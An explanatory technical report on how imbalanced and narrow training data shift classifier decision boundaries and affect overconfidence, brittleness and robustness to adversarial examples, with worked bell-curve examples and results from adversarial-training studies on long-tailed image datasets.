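# Imbalanced and narrow training data as a cause of overconfidence, brittleness and adversarial vulnerability

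## How classifiers learn from examples and how they are attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a photograph as a kind of animal, or a network connection as benign or malicious. Machine learning produces such a program from labelled examples instead of hand-written rules, so its behaviour depends on which examples were collected and how many there are of each class. In *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, Yan, Lang and Li (2026) trained LUCID, a published neural-network detector, to detect malicious network traffic. It scored well on test traffic from the same laboratory testbed as its training data, but its score fell sharply when they altered or removed three incidental features, including a buffer size that the sending computer can set freely.

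*LUCID* (Doriguzzi-Corin, 2020) presented the detector as a way to catch denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a service offline) that needed little computation and matched the best accuracy of the time. The features that Yan and colleagues changed reflected how a laboratory had gathered its data. In that data, malicious connections lasted much longer than benign ones, one attack tool always used the same buffer size, and the capture software tagged the two kinds of traffic differently. Yan and colleagues changed these features in an experiment, but an attacker who knew what the detector relied on could easily shorten a connection or set another buffer size.

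### Scores, probabilities and average loss

A typical classifier computes one number, a score, for each class and answers with the class whose score is highest. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a traffic detector gives a connection a score of 3 for benign, 1 for botnet (traffic from a hijacked computer under remote control) and 0 for port scan (a probe for open services). The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The detector answers "benign" with a confidence of 84.4%, where confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. The formula does not ensure that 84.4% of answers given with this confidence are correct.

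The loss measures the model's error during training. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the connection was benign, 2.17 if it was botnet traffic and 3.17 if it was a port scan. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its scores, in small steps that lower the average loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the goal as the lowest expected loss over the whole distribution from which examples come. In practice, training minimises the average loss over a finite set of n examples that stands in for that distribution.

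Nothing in that average mentions classes, but sorting its terms by class shows how much each one counts. If class 1 has n₁ examples, class 2 has n₂, and so on, then

average loss = (n₁/n) × (average loss in class 1) + (n₂/n) × (average loss in class 2) + …

Each class therefore has weight in proportion to its count, and these weights can be very uneven. In CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded network traffic, 80.30% of the traffic is benign, 0.07% is botnet traffic, and 0.0004% is attacks through the Heartbleed software flaw, according to *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020). If training cut the average loss on botnet traffic from 2.17 to 0.17, the difference between missing it and catching it, the overall average would fall by 0.0014. Cutting the average loss on benign traffic by less than 0.002 would have the same effect.

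The number of examples in a class determines its weight in the loss, but its influence on the parameters changes during training. Examples that the model already classifies correctly with a probability near 1 have almost no loss and barely change the parameters, so a class with few examples can regain some influence later on.

### The decision boundary and the margin

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two highest scores tie and its answer switches. An input's margin is its distance from that boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer.

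For example, suppose a two-class model with two input features has a score difference of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where a positive value means class A. The boundary is the line where the difference is zero. At the input (3, 4) the difference is 20, and dividing it by 5, the length of the coefficient vector (3, 4), gives a margin of 4. Softmax turns a difference of 20 into a confidence of almost exactly 100%. Dividing all three coefficients by 20 reduces the difference to 1 and the confidence to 73%, but doesn't change the boundary or the margin.

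So confidence and margin are separate quantities, including in large networks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, rescaled the last layer of an image classifier by powers of ten. Its outputs ranged from near certainty in one class to nearly equal probabilities for every class, but its answers stayed the same. Any argument that a model is easy to fool because it is too confident therefore has to show how the two are connected.

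### What attackers do and what they know

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. A poisoning attack adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Backdoor poisoning needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs they want misclassified.

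Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they know everything, including the model's parameters and training data. In a black-box attack they can at most submit inputs and read the answers, and in a grey-box attack their knowledge falls between the two. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries despite the attacker's limited access. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the real target. Many real attackers do not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 evasive samples among them, which attackers had made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

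Measuring an attack requires a limit on how far the attacker may go. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. Take an input that the model classifies correctly, a way of measuring distance, and a limit ε. An adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of the original that gets a different answer. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, list the usual distances, which a change of 3 in one feature, 4 in another and 0 in all the rest can illustrate:

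| Distance | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 7 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 5 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 4 |

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten equally large classes, a common limit is 8/255 in L∞, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8 steps. People barely notice such a change. Distances like L∞ suit images better than network traffic or software, where the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it hinders the attacker. An attacker may be able to lengthen a connection by several minutes without harming the attack, while one wrong byte in a packet header can break it.

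Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack of a specified strength has altered the inputs. The difference between them is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push them across. Wu and colleagues call this share the boundary error.

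### Training against attacks, and testing the result

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss, S for the set of allowed changes δ, and (x, y) for an input and its label, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

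The attacker's task, the inner maximisation, is to find the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the average of these worst-case losses. Each example counts equally in that average, so a common class still has more weight than a rare one.

Two attacks are standard tests. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the altered input back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks that need no tuning, two of which are refinements of PGD. It counts an answer as robust only if all four fail.

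The heavier test is needed because PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the margin. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can stall when a model's confidence is close to 100% and that gradient shrinks to zero. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The rescaling experiment by Wu and colleagues shows the same flaw in PGD. Scaling the scores up or down raised robust accuracy under PGD but did not change it under AutoAttack.

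Adversarial training makes classifiers less vulnerable to attack but does not fully protect them. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel surveyed in *VanillaBench* (2026) has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, so a change of 8 colour steps can still make it misclassify nearly one in five of the images it gets right. Bunzel also found that clean accuracy across 96 such models was, on average, 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a similar architecture.

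### Five notions that often run together

Class imbalance means that some classes have many more training examples than others. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the most common class divided by the number in the rarest. It is roughly 200,000 for the traffic shares above. This report uses "common" and "rare" for what researchers call "head" and "tail" classes in "long-tailed" data.

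Narrow data cover only a small part of the inputs the model will receive, however many examples there are and however balanced the classes. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers usually treat as balanced, is narrow in at least one respect. As *Objaverse* (2022) points out, people tend to photograph objects from the front, and they rarely photograph a television from behind. A thousand photographs of televisions from the front give the class its full weight in the average loss but contain no information about what the back looks like.

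Adding copies of existing examples does not help when an attribute is rare within a class. In *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured what share of each class's training examples show each visual attribute. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the share was below 5% for 26.9% of the class-attribute pairs. Resampling the data until the classes were equal left the ranking of the pairs largely unchanged, as one would expect, since repeating a class's examples does not change the mix of attributes within it.

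Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, give a formula for how many groups a random sample covers. If a large pool contains r equally common groups and someone draws k examples at random, the expected number of groups with at least one example is r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ). Ten draws from ten groups reach only about 6.5 of them on average. The other draws repeat a group already covered, which adds almost nothing. Bai and Zhi conclude that balancing by label is enough when the labels name the groups that the model must cover, but not when the groups are finer than the labels.

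A classifier is overconfident on a given set of inputs when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. Several calibration measures quantify this gap. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) uses "overconfidence" only for near-certain answers on inputs unlike anything in the training distribution. Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy on inputs that differ slightly from the training data, whether or not an attacker is involved.

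A model can be brittle and underconfident at once. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) scaled down the scores of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative until its average confidence was 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. It still classified 89% of reviews correctly. Four attacks that swapped words or characters cut its accuracy to between 21% and 32%, close to the results for the unscaled model, so lowering its confidence gave almost no protection. Still, overconfidence and weakness under attack often occur together, and *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that adversarially trained image classifiers tend to be less overconfident than ordinary ones.

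Adversarial vulnerability is the ease with which someone who chooses inputs or training examples can make a model err. Unlike brittleness, it requires an adversary. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes how an intrusion detector can learn to tell attacks from benign traffic by a packet's time-to-live value, which reflects the sender's operating system and distance in network hops. That rule breaks when the detector is installed on another network, even if nobody is trying to fool it. A backdoored model, by contrast, can perform well under every natural change and fail only on inputs that carry the attacker's pattern. Rare cases, natural changes and deliberate attacks therefore need separate tests, since a bad result on one does not settle the others.

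### The causal claim

The argument that leads from the training data to the successful attack has three premises:

1. Skewed or narrow training data shape a model unevenly, so that it fits common patterns closely and the rest loosely or not at all.
2. The uneven model errs where training examples were thin.
3. An attacker can reach those places at low cost.

Each step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. What a model learns from common patterns may carry over to rare ones, in which case having few rare examples does less harm than expected. Or the model may make errors that attackers cannot exploit, because malware altered enough to trigger them no longer runs. Overconfidence adds to the argument but is not a step in it. If confidence stays high where the model errs, the confidence scores give no warning of the errors, whether or not high confidence made the attack easier.

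CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size, yet models trained on it still misclassify images after small adversarial changes, so class imbalance is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Imbalance may still contribute, as may narrow coverage, which can occur even when classes are equal in size. The following sections test each premise, starting with how unequal class counts affect the decision boundary.

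## How class imbalance moves the decision boundary

The effect of class imbalance is easiest to see with one input feature and two classes whose values follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives the best linear boundary for such data in any number of dimensions, with and without an attacker. It assumes unlimited training data, so imbalance affects the result only through the class frequencies and not through a shortage of rare examples.

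### Two bell curves

If the two classes follow normal curves with variance 1, and the common class has mean −D/2 and the rare class has mean D/2, then the rare curve is exp(Dx) times as high as the common one at an input x. When the common class has R times as many examples, the input is more likely to be rare only if exp(Dx) exceeds R, that is, if x is greater than (log R)/D, using the natural logarithm. With equal counts, log R is zero and the boundary lies midway between the means. As R increases above 1, the boundary shifts from this midpoint toward the rare mean by (log R)/D.

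Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The error rates are then

rare-class error = Φ(−D/2 + log R / D)

common-class error = Φ(−D/2 − log R / D)

With D = 4 and equal counts, both classes have an error rate of Φ(−2), or 2.3%. With R = 100, the boundary moves 4.61/4, or 1.15, toward the rare mean, so the distance between them falls from 2 to 0.85. Rare-class error rises to about 20%, and common-class error falls to about 0.08%.

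This shift is right for this data because it reduces the total number of errors. Out of 10,000 common and 100 rare inputs, the midpoint boundary misclassifies about 228 common and 2 rare ones, for a total of 230. The shifted boundary misclassifies about 8 common and 20 rare ones, for a total of 28.

The increase in rare-class error depends on the distance D between the means as well as on R. At D = 6, a ratio of 100 raises the error from 0.13% to only 1.3%. At D = 2, the same ratio moves the boundary past the rare mean and raises the error from 16% to 90%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, prove that when two bell-curve classes are imbalanced enough, the gap between their error rates is wider if the classes are harder to separate.

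### Training against an attack on skewed data

An attacker who can shift any input by up to 0.5 can push every input within 0.5 of the boundary across it. This changes the error rates as much as moving both means 0.5 closer to the boundary would. Under this attack, rare-class error is about 36% with the boundary that suits a ratio of 100, compared with 6.7% with the midpoint boundary.

Adversarial training on the same data can make the rare class worse off. Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to ε. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the boundary with the lowest total error under attack is the one that would be best without an attack if the means were 2ε closer together. In the example, ε is 0.5, so the distance shrinks from 4 to 3 and the boundary's shift toward the rare mean grows from 1.15 to 4.61/3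 = 1.54. This leaves the rare mean 0.46 from the boundary, so the attacker can push even a typical rare input across.

| Boundary | Rare error, clean | Common error, clean | Rare error, attacked | Common error, attacked | Total error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Best for R = 100 without an attack | 20% | 0.08% | 36% | 0.40% | 0.76% |
| Best for R = 100 under attack | 32% | 0.02% | 51% | 0.12% | 0.63% |

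The training achieves its objective of lowering total error under attack, which falls from 0.76% to 0.63%. It does this by reducing errors on the common class while increasing them on the rare class, and the total falls because there are 100 common inputs for every rare one. A classifier that always answered "common" would have a total error of 0.99%, whatever the attacker did.

Dobriban and colleagues describe the effect as an amplified imbalance. In the example, defending against shifts of 0.5 puts the boundary where ordinary training would put it if the ratio were 100 to the power 4/3, or about 464. When the classes have equal counts, the same boundary minimises error with and without the attack, but otherwise no classifier minimises both. With three classes, defending against the attack can remove one class from the predictions. In an example with class shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, where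 the smallest class lies between the others, a classifier that never predicts the middle class does better under attack than the best ordinary classifier.

### Direction, norm and heavy tails

With many features, the weights of a linear classifier form a vector, which has a direction and a length, or norm. Hu and colleagues split the cost of robustness accordingly. For features that vary independently with unit variance, the clean error of the robust classifier on the rare class is

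Φ(−(distance between the means along v)/2 + log R / s)

where v is the classifier's weight vector and s is its norm. For the common class, the second term has a minus sign. A change of direction reduces the distance in the first term, which raises the error on both classes. A smaller norm makes the second term larger, which moves errors from the common class to the rare one. In the example above the direction stays the same and the norm falls from 4 to 3, so all of the harm to the rare class comes from the norm.

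Under an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each feature separately, both the direction and the position of the boundary can change. Hu and colleagues take 4 strong features, whose class means are 1 and −1, and 48 weak ones, whose class means are 0.5 and −0.5. The common class is about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one, and the attacker may shift every feature by 0.75. This shift can reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean, so the best robust classifier ignores all 48 weak features, which changes the boundary's direction. On clean inputs, the ordinary classifier errs on fewer than 0.1% of either class. The robust one is equally accurate on the common class but misclassifies half of the rare one. With equal class counts, the formula gives the robust classifier an error rate of 2.3% on each class, which is due to the change of direction. The modest imbalance explains the rise from 2.3%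 to 50% on the rare class.

These results depend on how quickly the curves fall off. For bell curves, the evidence from an input far enough to the rare side outweighs any imbalance. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails, and for two Cauchy curves 4 units apart, the rare curve is at most about 18 times as high as the common one. At a ratio of 100, the best classifier therefore never predicts "rare", whether or not it has to withstand an attack. Hu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the ratio is large enough relative to the distance between the curves' centers.

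If the Cauchy curves are far apart, defending against the attack even helps the rare class. At a ratio of 4 with means 20 apart, the best boundary lies about 6.6 from the rare mean, roughly a third of the way to the common one. Defending against shifts of up to 1 moves it to about 7.0, farther from the rare class. Whether robustness widens the gap between the classes therefore depends partly on the data. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the extra gap grew with imbalance on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

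### When the attacker chooses the class

The shifted boundary is best only if classes appear in the same proportions as in training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that class frequencies do not constrain an attacker, who can deliberately target rare classes. In security, attackers often do this without any special strategy, because someone who spreads malware submits only malware.

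In the example with D = 4 and R = 100, the shifted boundary makes fewer errors than the midpoint as long as rare inputs are less than about 11% of the total. They were about 1% in training, so their share can rise somewhat before the midpoint becomes the better choice, but an attacker who submits only rare inputs far exceeds that limit. Each rare input has a 20% chance of getting past the shifted boundary unaltered, and a 36% chance if altered by 0.5. If the attempts are independent, five altered inputs give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 29% against the midpoint boundary.

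A natural change in class frequencies can expose the same weakness. If a rare disease becomes common, a classifier trained before the outbreak will miss many cases even though nobody is trying to fool it. An attacker can change the frequencies at will and can also push inputs towards the boundary.

The argument fails for an attacker who cannot choose the class. Suppose someone tampers with the link between a camera and a classifier. They can shift every image by 0.5 but cannot control what passes in front of the camera, so common inputs still outnumber rare ones by 100 to 1. The relevant measure is then the total error under attack, with each class weighted by its frequency, which Dobriban and colleagues minimise. This error is 0.76% for the shifted boundary, 0.63% for the one from adversarial training, and 6.7% for the midpoint. Moving the boundary to the midpoint to correct for the imbalance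 would therefore give this attacker roughly nine to eleven times as many successes.

That conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally harmful. If the tamperer cares only about hiding tumours in medical scans, the shifted boundary helps them even though they cannot choose the patients. A defender can compensate by weighting errors on the rare class more heavily. Wang and colleagues show that a weight of ρ on the rare class changes the log R in the shift to log(R/ρ). If missing a rare input is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best boundary is back at the midpoint when R is 100.

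### Classifiers that fit every training example

The analysis so far assumes linear classifiers and unlimited data, while deep networks are nonlinear and train on limited data. The restriction to linear classifiers matters less than it seems, because Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two bell curves of equal width and an L2 limit on the attack, no classifier, including a deep network, has a lower error under attack than the best linear one. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) adapts an earlier proof to reach a similar result for imbalanced classes whose features may be correlated. Real data can have other shapes, for which a curved boundary would be better.

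When data are so limited that a model has many features for each example, some boundary usually puts every training example on the correct side. Training with little or no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) then tends towards the max-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) notes that giving the rare class more weight in the loss does not move this boundary, because only the nearest examples determine it.

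Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, prove that class proportions still matter. They study max-margin classifiers on two normally distributed classes when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Such a classifier reaches zero training error partly by fitting the noise in individual examples. Its capacity to do this is limited, and moving a few rare examples to the correct side uses less of it than moving many common ones. The rare examples end up on the correct side in training, but new rare inputs do not benefit because their noise is different. In a simulation with 4,000 features and 10,000 examples, 15% of them rare, the fit pushed more than half of the rare training examples to the margin.

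The resulting error rates on new inputs resemble those from the first example. If m is half the distance between the means, they are

rare-class error = Φ(−ρm + t)

common-class error = Φ(−ρm − t)

Here ρ measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the shift towards the rare class. This ρ is unrelated to the loss weight above. In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, rare-class error approached 100% as the rare class's share shrank towards zero, even though the classifier made no training errors.

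One remedy is to require a larger margin for rare training examples than for common ones. Lyu and colleagues show that this moves the boundary without changing its direction, and that the best choice makes the two error rates equal. As a rough guide, the rare class's margin should be 1/√(its share of the data) times the common class's, or about 10 times for a share of 1%. If the difference between the classes is too weak for the amount of data and the degree of imbalance, no choice of margins does better than guessing.

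Cao and colleagues also aim for good accuracy when all classes count equally, but arrive at a smaller correction. For two classes, they minimise an upper limit on the error and find that each class's margin should be proportional to its number of examples to the power −1/4. At a ratio of 100, the rare class gets a margin about 3.2 times as large. They apply the same rule to networks with many classes by subtracting the correct class's margin from its score during training, so the network must favour a rare class more strongly to reach the same loss. The two factors differ because Cao and colleagues' limit holds for data of any shape, while Lyu and colleagues calculate the exact error for bell curves.

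### Minority collapse

Imbalance can also erase the boundaries between rare classes. The last layer of a typical network has one weight vector per class and multiplies it by the features from the earlier layers to get that class's score. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang et al., 2021) analyses this layer by assuming that training can set each example's features freely, within a limit on their size. When all classes have the same number of examples, the weight vectors spread as far apart as possible, with the same angle between any two (about 96 degrees for ten classes).

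As the imbalance ratio rises, the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrink, reaching zero at a finite ratio. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. The network then gives all rare classes the same probability whatever the input, so no margin separates them. They found the same collapse in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They remark that adversarial changes would make the problem worse, but their analysis does not include an attacker.

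The threshold depends heavily on regularisation. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, calculate that collapse occurs once

R ≥ (1/a) × (1/(λ√n) − b)

where a and b are the numbers of common and rare classes, n is the number of examples in each rare class, and λ is the strength of regularisation. With five common and five rare classes, 100 examples in each rare class and λ = 0.005, the threshold is a ratio of only 3. Hong and Ling trained a network on CIFAR-10 with these settings and saw the collapse where the formula predicts it. If λ were ten times smaller, the threshold would rise to 39. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) also derives an exact threshold, for a model whose features cannot be negative, as in many real networks.

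More data also help. Hong and Ling find that the equal angles gradually return if the number of examples grows while the ratio stays fixed and λ shrinks in proportion. This takes a great deal of data, because the remaining distortion shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of examples. They caution that their theory only partly explains real networks. For example, it overestimates how much regularisation or imbalance is needed for all classes to merge.

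A collapsed network cannot fit every training example, because it cannot tell its rare classes apart. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies networks that reach zero training error, using a similar simplified model and letting the regularisation shrink to zero. In the best solution, the correct class's score exceeds every other score by the same amount for every training example, however unequal the class sizes are. In the paper's experiments, real networks approached this solution more slowly as the imbalance grew.

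This apparent benefit for rare classes applies only to the training examples. The max-margin classifiers that Lyu and colleagues analyse also have the same minimum training margin for both classes, yet new inputs from the rare class still fall closer to the boundary than new inputs from the common class.

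## Measured robustness of rare classes and the effect of rebalancing

Most measurements of rare-class robustness come from standard image datasets that researchers have thinned out class by class. The usual recipe, which Zhang and colleagues follow, puts the classes in a fixed order and makes each one smaller than the last by a constant factor. With C classes and an imbalance ratio of K, the number of training images in class i is

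nᵢ = n₁ × K^(−(i − 1)/(C − 1))

The original CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At a ratio of 50, its long-tailed version, CIFAR-10-LT, keeps all 5,000 images of aeroplanes, about 3,240 of cars, 2,100 of birds, and so on down to 100 of trucks, or about 14,000 in total. The same formula produces CIFAR-100-LT and Tiny-ImageNet-LT from datasets with 100 and 200 classes, usually at a ratio of 10. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes, whose sizes follow a different curve, from 1,280 images in the largest to 5 in the smallest.

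The test set normally keeps equal numbers of each class. If it had the training set's proportions, trucks would make up 0.7% of it, and misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a balanced test, the same failure lowers accuracy by ten points. However, a balanced test also lowers the accuracy of a model whose decision boundary suits the training frequencies. Part of any measured drop on rare classes therefore comes from the change in class frequencies between training and testing rather than from poor learning.

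### How accuracy falls from common to rare classes

Wu and colleagues, who began this line of research in 2021, trained the same kind of network on balanced CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-LT and measured each class separately. With ordinary training on the long-tailed data, clean accuracy was lower for rarer classes. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was also lower for rarer classes, and the gap in clean accuracy between common and rare classes widened. Adversarial training thus reduced clean accuracy most for the rare classes, as the analysis of two bell curves predicts.

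Over all classes at an imbalance ratio of 50, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 62.3% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 28.2%. The rarest class gets much less protection than the average. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) used a smaller network and reported results for the rarest class, trucks, separately. The adversarially trained network recognised 12.7% of unaltered trucks and 1.0% of trucks under a PGD attack, compared with 52.7% and 29.3% across all classes. Most of these errors are failures on a rare class rather than failures under attack, since the network misclassified about seven in eight unaltered trucks.

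Cho and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-LT whether adversarial training can leave a rare class less robust than ordinary training does, as it did in the bell-curve example. Under an attack of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, the adversarially trained network was more robust than the ordinary one over all classes together but less robust on the rarest class. The finding depends on the small attack, because at 8/255 Wu and colleagues measured 0% robustness for the ordinary network, and adversarial training cannot lower that.

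### What rebalancing changes

If rare classes fail because the decision boundary lies too close to them, moving it away should help. One simple method, balanced softmax, adds log nᵢ to the score of class i during training, where nᵢ is the number of training examples in that class, and omits it afterwards. If the most common class has 50 times as many examples as the rarest, its score is raised by 3.9 more. The network learns to compensate by giving rare classes higher scores, and it continues to do so after the added terms are removed. Subtracting log nᵢ from the scores of a network trained without this adjustment has nearly the same effect.

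Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with this correction and more than a dozen other methods. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50.

| Addition to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Resampling throughout training | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Resampling for one last epoch, final layer only | 70.9% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
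| Reweighting the loss | 64.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Larger margins for rare classes | 63.2% | 29.8% | 28.7% |
| Class-count correction during training | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% |
| Class-count correction after training | 74.3% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Dividing scores by a power of the class count | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| RoBal | 74.5% | 33.9% | 32.0% |

The class-count correction largely fixes the failure on rare cases but leaves most of the failure under attack. It raised clean accuracy by 12.1 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4, so the boundary error, which is the difference between the two accuracies, grew from 34.2% to 43.9%. In net terms, the attack could still overturn about four-fifths of the newly correct answers.

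The bell curves suggest a reason. If an attack is strong enough to cancel the distance between two class means, any shift of the boundary raises one class's robust accuracy by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. An attack of 8/255 on small photographs may be nearly that strong for many pairs of classes.

Resampling, which shows the network each class equally often, lowered both accuracies. At a ratio of 50, the network sees each truck image 50 times as often as each aeroplane image, and it can memorise the 100 truck images instead of learning what trucks have in common. When Wu and colleagues resampled only for the last layer and for one final epoch (a single pass through the data), clean accuracy rose to 70.9%. The harm therefore seems to come from the features that the earlier layers learn rather than the position of the boundary.

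The last layer of their own method, RoBal, compares only the directions of the feature and weight vectors, not their lengths. RoBal also sets margins by class and penalises differences between the outputs for an image before and after the attack. Together, these additions raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 points over the class-count correction alone. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) concluded that the correction was the only part RoBal needed, and named adversarial training with this correction alone AT-BSL.

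### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

Dividing each class's scores by a power of its class count appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost ten points under PGD, but by only 0.1 under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues traced such false gains to the way PGD chooses its direction. Let W be the weight vectors of the last layer, p the probabilities and y the correct class. The direction in feature space that raises the loss fastest is

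sum over all i ≠ y of pᵢ × (Wᵢ − W_y)

Each wrong class thus pulls the image towards itself with a strength equal to its probability. This normally makes the attack efficient, because the strongest pull comes from the class the network most easily confuses with the right one. In the earlier example of a traffic detector with scores of 3 for benign, 1 for botnet and 0 for port scan, the pull towards botnet is 2.7 times as strong as the pull towards port scan.

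Multiplying the scores by ten turns them into 30, 10 and 0. The probability of botnet drops to about two in a billion, the probability of port scan is even smaller, and the gradient nearly vanishes. When Wu and colleagues scaled up their network's scores in this way, the share of pixels with a zero gradient approached the clean accuracy. The attack had stalled on the images that the network classified correctly, which are the only ones it needs to change.

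Dividing the scores by ten gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29%. The two wrong classes then influence the attack almost equally, so it moves towards the average of all wrong classes instead of the nearest one. That direction depends only on the correct class, so it is the same for every aeroplane and at every step, and an attack of twenty steps achieves little more than an attack of one.

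Rebalancing can cause the second problem as a side effect. The method in the table divides the scores of a class with n examples by n to the power 0.3, which shrinks them about 13-fold for aeroplanes and 4-fold for trucks. The answers improve because the common classes' scores shrink more, but the scores also move closer together and PGD becomes a weaker attack.

The same caution applies to later work. In tests by Cho and colleagues, RoBal beat plain adversarial training by 6.0 points under PGD and by 1.3 under AutoAttack. Their figures for rare classes, like many others in this literature, come from PGD alone and are best read as upper limits on robustness.

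### Frequency, count and difficulty

A rare class has a smaller share of the training set than a common one, and fewer examples in absolute terms. Raising the imbalance ratio changes both. When Wu and colleagues raised the ratio from 10 to 100, accuracy under AutoAttack after plain adversarial training fell from 35.5% to 26.0%, but the training set also shrank from about 20,400 images to 12,400.

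To separate the effects of count and frequency, they trained on a third dataset with as many images in total as CIFAR-10-LT, divided equally at about 1,400 per class. Accuracy in every class was lower than with the full dataset, which shows the effect of count. The effect of frequency appeared in the common classes of CIFAR-10-LT, which were more robust than the same classes in either balanced dataset. The boundary's shift away from common classes can explain this difference. Extra examples cannot, because the full and long-tailed datasets both contain 5,000 aeroplanes.

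An experiment by Cho and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of frequency on rare classes. They balanced CIFAR-100-LT, at an imbalance ratio of 10, by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones, without adding any new images. After adversarial training on the original set, accuracy under PGD was 7.7% for the ten rarest classes and 17.3% for all classes. After training on the balanced set, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. Balancing nearly closed the gap but lowered the average. Both accuracies remained low, and repetition could do little about that because each of the rarest classes had only about 50 to 60 different images. Larger and synthetic datasets address this shortage directly.

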